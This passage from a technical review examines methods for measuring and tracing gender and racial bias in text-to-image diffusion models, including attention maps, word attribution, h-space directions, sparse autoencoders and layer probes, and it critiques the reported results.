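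The other score, δ, can miss a reversal because it compares absolute values. A concept that leans male by 0.03 in the text and female by 0.03 in the images gets a δ of zero.

The scores also don't isolate the diffusion process. Mandal and colleagues had no access to DALL-E 2's activations, so they passed the finished pictures through CLIP. The difference between text and picture therefore includes everything the generator did, along with any bias in how CLIP encodes images. Stable Diffusion 2 also uses OpenCLIP as its encoder, while the scores came from different CLIP models. The results show that associations with women were stronger in the pictures than in the text, but they don't show at which stage the associations grew.

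### When "person" means "man"

Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, came closer to the inside of the model by recording the latent image before the decoder turned it into pixels. They used about 73,000 sentences, mostly captions that contained "person" or "people" and no other word for a human. From each they made a feminine and a masculine version that differed only in the gender word, and gave all three the same seed. They then measured whether the neutral version was more similar to the feminine or the masculine one. For one set of captions, the average similarities were:

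| Stage | Stable Diffusion 1.4: to feminine / masculine | Stable Diffusion 2.0: to feminine / masculine |
|---|---|---|
| Text embedding | 0.909 / 0.931 | 0.980 / 0.982 |
| Final latent image | 0.770 / 0.798 | 0.767 / 0.790 |
| Visual structure of the picture | 0.516 / 0.543 | 0.543 / 0.571 |
| Picture content, as judged by an image-recognition model | 0.543 / 0.576 | 0.545 / 0.581 |

The neutral version was closer to the masculine one at every stage, for all five sets of sentences and all three versions of Stable Diffusion. A further test with one caption and 1,000 seeds gave the same result, so the pattern does not depend on a few unusual seeds.

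Wu and colleagues conclude that the bias originates in the text embedding and persists through the later stages. The order of the stages fits this conclusion, but the size of the masculine advantage at each stage does not settle it. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the advantage is 0.022 in the text and 0.028 in the latent image. In version 2.0, it is only 0.002 in the text but still 0.023 in the latent image. Similarities from different encoders are not strictly comparable, so the small difference in the text might still be important. Alternatively, the denoising network may have its own association between "person" and men, and produce much of the skew from a nearly neutral embedding.

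The gender word also changed the objects around the person. Wu and colleagues used an object detector and calculated a score for each object:

bias score = count in masculine images / (count in masculine images + count in feminine images)

The full formula adjusts for unequal numbers of prompts, but here the numbers are equal. In one set of captions, "child" scored 0.31, "salad" 0.22 and "baseball team" 0.91 for Stable Diffusion 2.0. When the researchers compared the full range of objects in each picture, the neutral images again resembled the masculine ones more than the feminine ones.

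Some of the individual scores are doubtful. In another set, "cocktail dress" had a score of 1, meaning it appeared only with men, while "dress" had 0.09. The detector probably mistook men's formal clothes for dresses.

### Dividing responsibility among the words

Swapping "person" for "man" tests only the word that names a gender. To find which ordinary word in a prompt causes a gender skew, Lin, Monteiro Paes and colleagues (2023), in *Word-Level Explanations for Analyzing Bias in Text-to-Image Models*, replaced the words one at a time. Deleting "doctor" from "A respected doctor at the hospital" would leave an ungrammatical sentence, so they used BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, to supply alternatives such as "physician", "surgeon" and "official". Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated an image for each new prompt, and CLIP labelled the gender. They measured a word's influence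 as the drop in the share of men when other words replaced it.

| Word replaced | Share of women | Influence towards men |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | – |
| a | 13.3% | −0.027 |
| respected | 26.7% | +0.107 |
| doctor | 53.3% | +0.373 |
| at | 20.0% | +0.040 |
| the | 20.0% | +0.040 |
| hospital | 0.0% | −0.160 |

By this measure, "doctor" accounts for most of the skew, while "hospital" shifts the images towards women. Only the score for "doctor" is clearly larger than the likely noise. All the shares in the rows for replaced words are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 images per word. With so few images, a change of two or three moves a share by 13 to 20 percentage points.

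An influence score also depends on which alternatives BERT proposes. Those for "respected" included "female", which produces women directly, regardless of any association between respect and gender. Those for "doctor" included "nurse", so the score partly reflects the association between nurses and women.

Replacing single words fails when several words each suffice to produce the skew. For "the ceo of a fortune 500 company", every image showed a man whichever word the researchers replaced, so every score was zero. Lin and colleagues therefore also replaced words in combination. Their general formula is based on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it together:

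influence of word i = Σ_S [P_S(man) − P_{S+i}(man)] / C(k − 1, |S|)

S is a set of other words that BERT has already replaced, P_S(man) is the share of men after that replacement, and P_{S+i}(man) is the share after word i is replaced too. The formula averages over the C(k − 1, |S|) possible sets of the same size as S, where k is the number of words in the prompt. When the researchers allowed two replacements at a time, "ceo" and "company" had the highest scores.

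True Shapley values account for word sets of every size and add up exactly to the total effect. Lin and colleagues use only small sets to save computation, so their scores rank the words but don't divide the skew exactly among them.

In a larger run with 150 prompts of the form "a confident doctor at the mall", the words "nurse", "caring", "sensitive" and "salon" shifted the images towards women, and "doctor", "scientist", "confident" and "rational" towards men. Because the researchers changed the words, this is evidence that the words caused the shifts, at least relative to their replacements.

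### Which regions draw on which word

The cross-attention weights seem to show which parts of the picture a word affects. The DAAM method adds up the weights for one word across all layers and steps of the U-Net, then enlarges the result to the picture's size. The bright areas of this map are the regions where the word's weights are highest.

Wu and colleagues used such maps to sort the objects in their images. An object counts as "guided" if a word's map covers enough of it, and as "explicit" if the prompt names it. An extended version of their work, *Revealing Gender Bias from Prompt to Image in Stable Diffusion* (2025), gives the threshold as 70% of the object's area, or 25% for people, since the map for "woman" may cover only her face. For the prompt "young women having a picnic at the park during daytime", four of the five resulting groups look like this:

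| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Not in the prompt, but guided by a word | basket, within the map of "picnic" |
| In the prompt, but not guided | park |
| Neither in the prompt nor guided | grass |
| In the prompt, but not found in the picture | daytime |

The fifth group contains objects that are named in the prompt and guided by a word in it. In every set of captions, objects not named in the prompt differed significantly between masculine and feminine images, while named objects mostly did not. The researchers advise users to name the objects they want.

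Only COCO, by far the largest set with 51,219 groups of three prompts, showed differences in the named objects. Smaller differences can be detected in a larger sample, so differences in the other sets may have gone undetected. The sorting is also imprecise. In a check of 100 images, people often found women and streets that the detector had missed.

Chakraborty, Faklaris and colleagues (2025), in *BIASMAP*, turned attention maps into a measure of bias. They generated 100 faces for each of 20 occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and compared the map for the occupation with a map for gender or race. The prompt contained no word for gender, so they used a technique that computes a map for a word after the fact. It encodes a second sentence that contains the extra word and matches its keys against the queries that the image regions produced during generation. Each map then becomes a mask of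 its brightest areas, and the measure is the overlap of the two masks:

overlap = pixels in both masks / pixels in at least one mask

The researchers assume that if the same pixels respond to "nurse" and to gender, the model has entangled the two concepts. The average overlap was 0.363 for gender and 0.414 for race, about twice what unrelated masks would produce. The researchers' threshold puts the top 30% of pixels in each mask, so two unrelated masks would share 9% of the picture and together cover 51%, an overlap of 9/51, or 0.18.

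But high overlap does not go with a skewed output. The last column gives the difference between the shares of men and women, where 1 means that every face has the same gender:

| Occupation | Overlap with gender map | Gender gap in the images |
|---|---|---|
| Journalist | 0.434 | 0.02 |
| Athlete | 0.487 | 0.32 |
| Nurse | 0.404 | 1.00 |
| Mechanic | 0.175 | 0.88 |

The map for "mechanic" overlaps with the gender map no more than expected by chance, yet 94% of the faces had the same gender. The map for "journalist" has high overlap, but the faces were almost evenly split between men and women. Across all 20 occupations, the correlation between overlap and the share of faces with the more common gender is about −0.3, which is not distinguishable from zero with so few occupations.

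Experiments that change the overlap or the gender gap also suggest that the two need not fall together. Chakraborty, Faklaris and colleagues adjusted the latent image during generation to push the two maps apart. This reduced the average overlap for gender from 0.363 to 0.215, but the gender gap fell only from 0.59 to 0.48. Fair Diffusion reduced the gap to 0.14, while the overlap rose to 0.393. The new method cut the race gap more, from 0.82 to 0.38, but it changes the whole latent image, so the smaller overlap may not be the cause.

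The researchers take the mismatch as evidence that hidden bias remains in the model even when its output is balanced. A simpler reading is that the overlap mostly measures where things appear in the image. All the prompts ask for a face, which shows both a person's gender and some signs of their job. In one example, the method moved the occupation map for an architect away from the face and towards professional markers. This separates the two concepts in space, but it doesn't make the architect less likely to be a man.

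### Associations that depend on the combination

Most audits use short prompts with one occupation. In *How Bias Binds*, Li, Chang and Chen (2025) examined prompts that also include an accessory or a colour, such as "an assistant wearing a pink hat". They compared CLIP's embedding of each word with the average embedding of 1,000 generated images of women and of men. "Pink" was close to the average for women, but "hat" was close to the average for men, so neither word alone predicts the effect of the phrase.

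They generated 200 images for each of 36 occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.5. They call their measure of skew the fairness discrepancy, but its values reach 0.97, and the usual formula for that quantity gives at most 0.71 for two groups. Their measure is probably the difference between the shares of men and women.

| Occupation | Skew, job alone | Skew with accessories and colours |
|---|---|---|
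| Assistant | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Secretary | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Mechanic | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Nurse | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Average for all occupations | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that combinations can amplify bias, and some clearly do. In a test with a different prompt, adding "wearing a scarf" raised the skew for assistants from below 0.6 to over 0.9. A blue hat increased the skew for physicians, perhaps because surgeons wear blue caps. But the average skew did not change, because other additions reduced it. A briefcase made secretaries less uniformly female. An audit of bare job titles can therefore be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about a particular prompt.

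The researchers also propose a score to predict trouble before any image exists. Each word i in the prompt receives a weight

exp[ (cos(main word, word i) + cos(gender k, word i)) / τ ]

where τ is a scaling constant. The score is the distance between 0.5 and the combined share of the surrounding words, for whichever gender gives the larger distance. A high value means that either the main word or its surroundings dominate. It does not indicate which gender will appear, and it depends on the length of the prompt. Four surrounding words with the same weight as the main word would already hold 80% of the total.

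More useful for tracing causes is an experiment in which they changed the word vectors. From a vector c they subtracted the part that points in the direction of "woman", s:

c* = c − (⟨c, s⟩ / ⟨s, s⟩) · s

Here ⟨c, s⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. For "a photo of an assistant wearing a pink hat", treating only "assistant", "pink" or "hat" in this way did not noticeably change the person's gender. Treating all the words of "an assistant", or all the words of "a pink hat", produced a man. When the researchers treated both phrases, the model drew only a hat, evidently because the direction for "woman" also contains much of what makes the model draw a human.

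Li and colleagues attribute the failure of the single-word changes to information leaking between neighbouring words. CLIP's design makes this likely, because each word's vector also draws on the words before it. The vector for "hat" already contains some information from "assistant" and "pink" when it reaches the denoising network.

### What would show that a word caused the attribute

Overlap between attention maps cannot show that a word caused an attribute. In BiasMap, the word for gender was not in the prompt during generation, so its map shows where the image would respond to the word, not where the word had an effect.

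The map for a word in the prompt can also mislead, because it shows only the word's weight in each region, while the region receives the word's value multiplied by that weight. Suppose a positive number in one entry of the values pushes a face towards looking male. In some region, "face" has a weight of 0.7 and a 0 in that entry, while "doctor" has a weight of 0.1 and a 2. "Face" then contributes nothing to that entry and "doctor" contributes 0.2, so the push towards a male face comes entirely from "doctor", even though the map for "face" is seven times as bright there.

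A researcher could test the effect of "doctor" directly by replacing the word's keys and values in the cross-attention layers with those of a neutral word such as "person", while keeping the seed and the rest of the prompt the same. If the share of men fell across many seeds, the word's vector would be part of the cause of the bias. The experiment needs two controls. An equally large change to another word should have little effect on gender, and the pictures should still show doctors, since a change that removes the occupation would also remove its associations.

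Li and colleagues' experiment has the right design but lacks the first control. Subtracting the direction for "woman" might produce men from almost any prompt, even if the original words carried no association. Their full method reduced the average skew from 0.69 to 0.04, but it repeatedly measures the gender shown in the emerging image and pushes the other way, so it could balance the output whatever the source of the skew.

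If the share of men stayed the same after the swap, the result would be harder to interpret, because traces of "doctor" in the vectors for the later words, or for the end marker where CLIP summarizes the prompt, might have preserved the skew. The researcher would have to replace those vectors as well. In a multimodal transformer, the word vectors also change as the image forms, so a single replacement at the start may not last. If the skew remained even after a complete replacement, it would have to come from the denoising network, for example from the self-attention between image regions.

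## Directions and sparse features inside the model

If a skew remains after an auditor has neutralised the relevant words, the next place to look is the denoising network. Most such audits of U-Net models examine h-space, the activations at the network's bottleneck. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) introduced h-space for editing images in *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*. They found that adding the same vector to these activations changes different images in a similar way and works at different denoising steps, and that larger multiples of the vector have larger effects.

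### Why a direction can match an attribute

The bottleneck holds a coarse summary of the picture. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas et al., 2023) studied a face generator that reduces a 256-by-256-pixel image to 512 grids of 8 by 8 numbers. Finer details can bypass the bottleneck through skip connections, which link the narrowing half of the U-Net directly to the widening half. When the researchers swapped the bottleneck activations of two images and kept the noise the same, the two people exchanged high-level traits such as gender, but each image kept its background.

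To find a direction for an attribute, they used a classifier to pick out generated images that clearly had it and images that clearly lacked it. The direction v is the average difference between the two sets, and adding a multiple of it edits a new image:

v = (1/n) · Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

h_edited = h + γ · v

Here hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are the bottleneck activations of an image with the attribute and one without it, n is the number of such pairs, and γ sets the strength of the edit. The images in a pair also differ in other ways, such as head position, but these differences tend to cancel in the average. A small number of examples was enough to find a usable "smile" direction. Random directions hardly altered the face at a scale where directions found from the data visibly changed pose or gender, and at larger scales they only degraded it.

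The other differences do not cancel out if they are correlated with the attribute. If older people in the sample wear glasses more often, the average difference for glasses will also partly reflect age. Haas and colleagues measured this effect by adding each direction to 100 random faces and recording how much CLIP's score for each attribute changed. They then used projection to remove each direction's overlap with the others and repeated the test. Li and colleagues later applied the same kind of projection to word vectors.

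| Direction added | Change in glasses | Change in age | Change in gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses, original | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Glasses, overlap removed | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Gender, original | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Gender, overlap removed | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

The original direction for glasses changed age and gender more than it changed glasses. The averaging would produce this overlap even in a network that represents the attributes separately, as long as they occur together in the sampled images, so the overlap does not prove that the network has fused them. The projection separated them fairly well, which is consistent with the network representing them separately.

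Researchers can also find directions without labels. Haas and colleagues found that the main axes of variation in activations across random faces correspond to pose, gender, age and smiling. The axes were less interpretable in models trained on churches and bedrooms, so the evidence for meaningful directions is strongest for aligned portraits, the kind of image many bias audits use.

### Comparing prompts by their distance in h-space

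A direction from labelled images covers only the attribute that someone labelled. Zeng, Chen and Wong (2025), in *SCALEX*, instead extract a vector for any prompt and compare prompts with each other. Bottleneck activations normally differ from one denoising step to the next, so the method uses a small add-on for Stable Diffusion that predicts the finished image in a single step. The activations during that prediction serve as the prompt's vector. With h₀, h_m and h_f as the vectors for "a doctor", "a male doctor" and "a female doctor", the score is

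Δ = d(h_f, h₀) − d(h_m, h₀)

where d is the cosine distance, or 1 minus the cosine similarity. Suppose "a doctor" has a similarity of 0.950 with "a male doctor" and 0.933 with "a female doctor". The distances are 0.050 and 0.067, so Δ is +0.017, and the neutral prompt is closer to the male version.

Zeng and colleagues calculated Δ for ten jobs, with ten scenes for each, such as a doctor examining an X-ray in a radiology room. As a check, they generated images from the neutral prompts and had CLIP label the gender. CLIP's labels matched human ones for 96% of 1,800 images. The results for six of the jobs were:

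| Job | Stable Diffusion 1.5: women | Δ | SDXL: women | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 58% | −0.0003 | 60% | +0.0107 |
| Scientist | 42% | +0.0088 | 33% | +0.0172 |
| Chef | 12% | +0.0138 | 3% | +0.0185 |
| Doctor | 45% | +0.0170 | 23% | +0.0371 |
| Police officer | 10% | +0.0295 | 7% | +0.0616 |
| Pilot | 2% | +0.0470 | 0% | +0.0917 |

For doctors, Δ is more than twice as high in SDXL as in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the share of women is about half as large. Across all ten jobs, those with a higher Δ generally had fewer women, with a rank correlation of about −0.8 in both generators. The exceptions are large, though. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, Δ is higher (more male) for doctors than for chefs, although women appear in 45% of the doctor images and only 12% of the chef images.

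The sign of Δ is also unreliable. SDXL produced more women than men for "teacher", but its score leans male. Zeng and colleagues point out that the distance also includes anything else that changes with the gender word, such as style, age or background. If "female" also makes the person younger and changes the pose, h_f will be further from the neutral prompt even when that prompt produces equal numbers of men and women. A score of zero therefore doesn't mean the images are balanced, and converting Δ into a share of women requires counting images first.

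Different gender words gave similar scores in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Scores from "woman" and "man" correlated at 0.92 with the original scores from "female" and "male", and scores from "Ms." and "Mr." correlated at 0.72. In SDXL, the correlation was only 0.50 for "Ms." and "Mr." and 0.62 for first names such as Sarah and John. Names may suggest an age or a region as well as a gender. A few of the supposedly neutral prompts also contain "his" or "her", as in a lawyer reviewing documents "at his desk", though this is a smaller flaw.

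The same vectors can rank descriptions that mention no gender. Among captions about hair, one for a bald head and a groomed beard was much closer to "a photo portrait of a man", and one for soft shoulder-length curls was closer to the portrait of a woman. Zeng and colleagues also clustered the vectors of captions from a collection of 24,700 food pictures. One cluster contained dishes that had only a square plate in common, and another contained rectangular plates. An auditor with a fixed list of attributes would probably not have looked for either.

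These comparisons are observational. In one test, Zeng and colleagues added the vector for a woman's portrait and subtracted the one for a man's, which turned a farmer and a scientist into women. This shows that the direction can control gender, but not that the distance between "doctor" and "male doctor" makes the generator draw men. The vector comes from the same prediction that determines the picture, so it probably reflects whether a seed will produce a man or a woman. For a familiar attribute such as gender, Δ may therefore be little more than an indirect way of counting the men and women in the images.

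### How DiffLens finds and changes sparse features

A single direction for gender combines everything that distinguishes pictures of men from pictures of women. Shi and colleagues tried to separate it into parts. Their method, DiffLens, trains a top-k sparse autoencoder on the bottleneck activations h. The encoder turns h into a much longer vector s and sets all but the k largest entries to zero, and the decoder rebuilds h from the entries that remain:

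s = TopK(W_enc · (h − b))

ĥ = W_dec · s + b

Training adjusts the weight matrices W_enc and W_dec and the offset b to minimize the loss ‖h − ĥ‖². For Stable Diffusion, s has 5,120 entries, of which DiffLens keeps 32 active. DiffLens uses the same autoencoder at every denoising step.

Next, DiffLens looks for the entries, or features, that matter for a chosen attribute. It needs a classifier F that reads the bottleneck activations and estimates the probability of a class such as "male" or "old". The influence of feature i comes from a method called integrated gradients:

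S(sᵢ) = (sᵢ − s′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(s′ + α(s − s′)) / ∂sᵢ dα

The vector s′ is a baseline, for example all zeros. As α goes from 0 to 1, the features move from the baseline to their actual values, and the integral averages how strongly F responds to feature i along the way. DiffLens sums these scores over 1,000 generated images and all steps, and in the main tests it keeps the 30 features with the highest totals.

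Two features are enough to see how this works. Suppose that for one face the encoder produces the values 4.0, 1.0 and 0.3. With k = 2, the last becomes zero. Suppose also that the first feature responds to a dark background and the second to a moustache, and that the classifier's probability of "male" is σ(0.1 · s₁ + 1.6 · s₂), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. With both features at zero the probability is σ(0) = 0.50, and with their actual values it is σ(2.0) = 0.88. The attribution scores divide the increase of 0.38 between them:

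| Feature | Activity | Contribution to the sum | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark background | 4.0 | 0.1 × 4.0 = 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Moustache | 1.0 | 1.6 × 1.0 = 1.6 | 0.30 |

The background is four times as active, but the moustache has four times the influence on the classifier. DiffLens can then multiply the chosen feature by a factor β or add a constant to it. With β = 1.5, the moustache rises from 1.0 to 1.5 and the probability of "male" rises to σ(2.8) = 0.94. The denoising network doesn't receive the rebuilt activation ĥ, which would contain the autoencoder's errors. It receives the original activation plus the decoded change:

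h_new = h + W_dec · (s_changed − s)

In the example, this adds 0.5 times the decoder's vector for the moustache and leaves everything else in h as it was.

### What the interventions achieved

Shi and colleagues tested DiffLens on P2, the face generator that takes no prompts, and on Stable Diffusion with prompts for four jobs: doctor, firefighter, nurse and receptionist. They compared it with several other methods, including one that learns a single h-space vector for each class, as Kwon and colleagues had done. The table gives the fairness discrepancy, which is 0 when all classes appear equally often.

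| Generator and attribute | Original | One vector per class | DiffLens | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2, gender | 0.226 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.048 |
| P2, age | 0.592 | 0.606 | 0.401 | 0.511 |
| P2, race | 0.718 | 0.317 | 0.447 | 0.494 |
| Stable Diffusion, gender | 0.564 | 0.408 | 0.046 | 0.050 |
| Stable Diffusion, age | 0.752 | 0.682 | 0.049 | 0.052 |
| Stable Diffusion, race | 0.558 | 0.524 | 0.401 | 0.175 |

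For gender in Stable Diffusion, the remaining discrepancy of 0.046 corresponds to a split of about 53 to 47. The result for race is much weaker. If the three smaller of the four groups had equal shares, the fall from 0.558 to 0.401 would mean that the largest group shrank from about 73% of the images to 60%. Shi and colleagues suggest that racial categories are hard to define and that unbalanced data may make them harder to learn. The best other method for race also works at the bottleneck, so that layer allows better control of race than the features DiffLens found.

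The low discrepancies for gender and age are only weak evidence that the features Shi and colleagues amplified caused the original bias, such as most doctors being male. For each batch of images, they choose one class at random with equal probability and amplify only its features. They set the strengths by hand: 1.4 to 1.5 for gender, 3 for old age, and 5 for Black people but 1.5 for Asian and Indian people. If the amplification were strong enough to determine the gender of every image, the random choice alone would produce equal shares, whatever had caused the original skew.

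An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, separates the effect of the autoencoder from that of the attribution step. It used P2 and gender. CLIP measures similarity by comparing each edited picture with the original, and the maximum score is 1.

| What DiffLens changes | Discrepancy | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Most active raw activations | 0.190 | 0.81 |
| Most active sparse features | 0.303 | 0.94 |
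| Most influential raw activations | 0.072 | 0.86 |
| Most influential sparse features | 0.002 | 0.95 |

Attribution accounts for most of the improvement in balance, since it lowers the discrepancy to 0.072 even without an autoencoder. The autoencoder mainly protects the rest of the picture, because changing sparse features largely avoided the damage to image quality caused by changing influential raw activations. DiffLens did not depend much on its settings. Ten features balanced gender about as well as 30, and larger values of k made the reconstruction more accurate but the balance slightly worse.

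For gender in P2, however, a single vector per class scored almost exactly as well as the sparse features. Shi and colleagues did find that the sparse features distorted the images less and better preserved glasses and smiles. The autoencoder also offers the possibility of naming individual features.

### Parts of a stereotype or cues for a classifier

Shi and colleagues found that the influential features for gender included short hair, a moustache, a side pose and a lowered head. Side pose was also influential for age, because it often appeared in images of older men. They relate the poses to photographic conventions that show men in more dynamic or indirect poses and women as younger and more polished. They conclude that DiffLens uncovers stereotypes in the generated images.

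Another explanation is that these are the cues a gender classifier uses. The attribution score measures a feature's effect on F, and F learned from generated pictures with gender labels. If men in those pictures turn sideways more often than women, F can use the pose as a clue, and the side-pose feature will get a high score even if it has no part in making the person male. For P2, the labels came from FairFace, which Shi and colleagues also used to evaluate the edited images. A cue that misleads FairFace could therefore have influenced both the choice of features and the measured success of the edits.

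For Stable Diffusion, the classifier's training images came from prompts such as "a male old Indian person", and the autoencoder's came from prompts that included both a group and a job. The features therefore describe what the generator draws when the prompt specifies a man. They may not capture what leads it to draw a man for "doctor" when the prompt doesn't specify gender.

The features also differ in whether they count as bias. Under Chakraborty and colleagues' standard, a beard is a legitimate way to show the requested gender, while a systematic difference in pose is a depiction bias. In some of the edited examples, gender changes while the side pose stays the same, and in others the pose changes while gender stays the same, so the generator can separate the two. An auditor could test whether the pose is part of the stereotype by comparing the pose feature's activity in same-seed pictures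 of men and women with the same job. To test whether the feature contributes to the depicted gender, the auditor could amplify it alone and have people, rather than a classifier, judge the gender of the person shown.

Shi and colleagues named the features by looking at pictures, and a short name can hide other things that a feature responds to. They also searched only for attributes they had chosen beforehand: two genders, three age groups and four racial categories. *RAIGen* avoids the second restriction. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the same kind of activations and gives each feature a score without using labels:

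minority score = distinctiveness × (1 − frequency)

Frequency is the share of a prompt's images in which the feature is active. Distinctiveness is the distance in CLIP's embedding space between the average image and the images that activate the feature most. Both are rescaled from 0 to 1. A feature with a frequency of 0.05 and a distinctiveness of 0.8 scores 0.76, while an equally distinctive one with a frequency of 0.9 scores 0.08. High scores can point to, for example, a female doctor or a doctor in a suit. The method uses an autoencoder with several levels of detail but analyzes only the coarsest, because finer levels tend to break one concept into many local parts. The method can find only what the generator draws at least occasionally, and a person still has to interpret the images.

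### Sparse features in the text encoder

Sparse autoencoders can also read the text side of a generator. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, trained one on activations from the second-to-last layer of Stable Diffusion's text encoder. The input was 257,478 short biographies from the web, labelled with one of 28 professions and with a gender inferred from pronouns. For each profession P, they averaged the sparse codes of the men's and the women's biographies and took the difference:

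Δ(P) = average code for men − average code for women

When a user's prompt includes one of these professions, the method decodes a small negative multiple of Δ(P) and adds it to the activation of the job word. For other professions, it combines the stored directions, giving more weight to those most similar to the new word.

The biographies still contain names and pronouns, so much of each direction may represent the difference between "he" and "she". The formula also subtracts the male direction from every profession, so it should move "plumber" away from men but also move "nurse" further towards women.

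The effect on the pictures was small. Wu, Wang and colleagues generated ten images for each of 83 professions and measured skew as the average share of the more common gender. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, skew fell from 85.18% to 83.49%, a difference of 14 images out of 830, which could be due to chance. A perfectly balanced generator would average about 62% on this test, because ten random draws rarely split evenly, so the method closed only a small part of the gap. In SDXL, skew fell by more than 6%, but a standard score for image quality and variety dropped from 13.79 to 10.25. The researchers describe the reduction in bias as substantial, which these results don't support.

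The text encoder may be important even if the effect is weak. The method changes the vector of only one word, and earlier experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that traces of that word in neighbouring vectors can preserve a gender association.

### Would another autoencoder find the same features?

An autoencoder starts from random weights, so an auditor who trains it twice may get two different lists of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on language models. In one layer of Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with 131,000 features shared only 30% of them when only the random seed differed. Top-k autoencoders, the type used in DiffLens and the text-side method, depended on the seed more than an older type that penalises activity instead of fixing the number of active features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the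 features are a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be treated as a complete list of what the model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a partial reply. They trained 96 top-k autoencoders on one layer of the language model GPT-2 and measured how often each feature returned:

reappearance rate = other runs with a matching feature / all other runs

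Two features match if their decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Features reappeared at an average rate of about 0.75, but few were near that average because many returned in almost every run and a smaller group returned in almost none. Removing a set of stable features clearly worsened the reconstruction and the model's predictions, while removing four times as many unstable ones changed little. The unstable features responded more often to punctuation and word fragments than to broader meanings.

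Both figures can be right, because the models and the sizes of the autoencoders differ. Gerasimov and colleagues also offer an explanation for the disagreement between runs. The unstable features did not return individually, but together they covered much the same region of activation space each time. Similarly, one person can describe locations on a map by distances north and east, and another by distances northeast and northwest. Their axes differ, but both describe the same plane. In a face generator, one run might separate short hair from moustaches, while another might separate faces with both from faces with only one.

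If this carries over to image generators, the effect on gender that DiffLens measures deserves more trust than the names it gives to individual features. DiffLens amplifies up to 30 features together, and their combined effect could survive a new seed even if the individual features changed. A claim that the generator has a distinct "side pose" component of masculinity is more fragile. Shi and colleagues varied k and the number of chosen features in their sensitivity tests, but an auditor would also want to vary the seed. Girrbach and colleagues did this in their study of training data, averaging over 24 autoencoders.

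An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features, so stability alone would not be enough. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Four kinds of autoencoder each reconstructed about 71% of the variation in these activations, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features. The fourth, the top-k type, recovered 43%, and nearly all of them when every feature was equally common. When frequencies were unequal, the autoencoders mostly missed the rare features. This matters for bias audits because a group that a generator seldom draws may be represented only by a rare feature.

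Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real language models and compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they had restricted part of the network to random values or kept it close to them. If the usual tests measure what an autoencoder has learned, the restricted versions should do much worse. They nearly matched the ordinary ones:

| Test | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
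| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted editing of the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Plausible names and successful edits are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. An autoencoder can pass these tests while its features stay close to their random starting values. One version that passed only had to keep each decoder vector at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start. That leaves considerable room for learning, so its success doesn't mean that training is useless.

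Shi and colleagues cite the low average cosine similarity of their decoder vectors, 0.04, as evidence that their features are separate. Random vectors with several hundred entries are also nearly perpendicular, so this measure cannot distinguish learned features from random ones. A better check would repeat DiffLens with a restricted autoencoder and the same attribution step. If the discrepancy for gender still fell to almost zero, the classifier would be mostly responsible for finding gender, and the named features would be one of many possible ways to describe it.

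SCALEX and DiffLens both examine the U-Net's bottleneck because directions there tend to have clear meanings, but neither compares it with other layers. The choice between a man and a woman could arise earlier in the U-Net and only become easy to read at the bottleneck, and using a different autoencoder would not rule this out. Multimodal transformers also have no bottleneck to examine.

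## Which layers decide what the prompt leaves open

In 2026, two research groups compared layers throughout the network, not only at the bottleneck. Zaleska and colleagues found that when the prompt doesn't state an attribute, a probe can read it best from the self-attention layers. Chen and colleagues studied multimodal transformers, which don't separate self-attention from cross-attention. They copied activations between runs whose prompts did state a gender or race, and found that a few layers were influential. The two methods may measure different things.

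### Probing for unstated attributes

Earlier work mostly used prompt injection to locate knowledge in a generator. One layer receives "a photo of a woman" while all the others receive "a photo of a doctor", and if the doctor becomes a woman, that layer can introduce gender. Zaleska and colleagues object that the injected words specify what the original prompt left open. The test may therefore show how a model follows an instruction rather than how it chooses details the prompt leaves out.

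They used open prompts instead, such as "portrait of a person indoors", and trained their probes on about 3,000 images. Each probe is a logistic regression that predicts the finished image's label from the activations of one layer at one denoising step, averaged over all image regions into a single vector H:

P(woman) = σ(w · H + b)

The layers to examine are those where the probes are most accurate. Open prompts produced too few examples of rare outcomes, such as old people, so the researchers compromised by adding prompts like "a person with gray hair", which nearly state the attribute.

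In Stable Diffusion 1.5, probes were most accurate near the middle of the U-Net, and those placed after self-attention clearly outperformed those after cross-attention. The design of cross-attention probably explains part of the difference. Each image region receives a weighted sum of the values of the prompt's words, and for a given prompt these values are the same for every seed, so the cross-attention outputs for pictures of men and women can differ only in the weights. Self-attention combines information from the image itself, which differs from seed to seed. Zaleska and colleagues suggest that it brings independent cues into agreement, such as a hairstyle in one region and lipstick in another, until the whole picture shows one gender.

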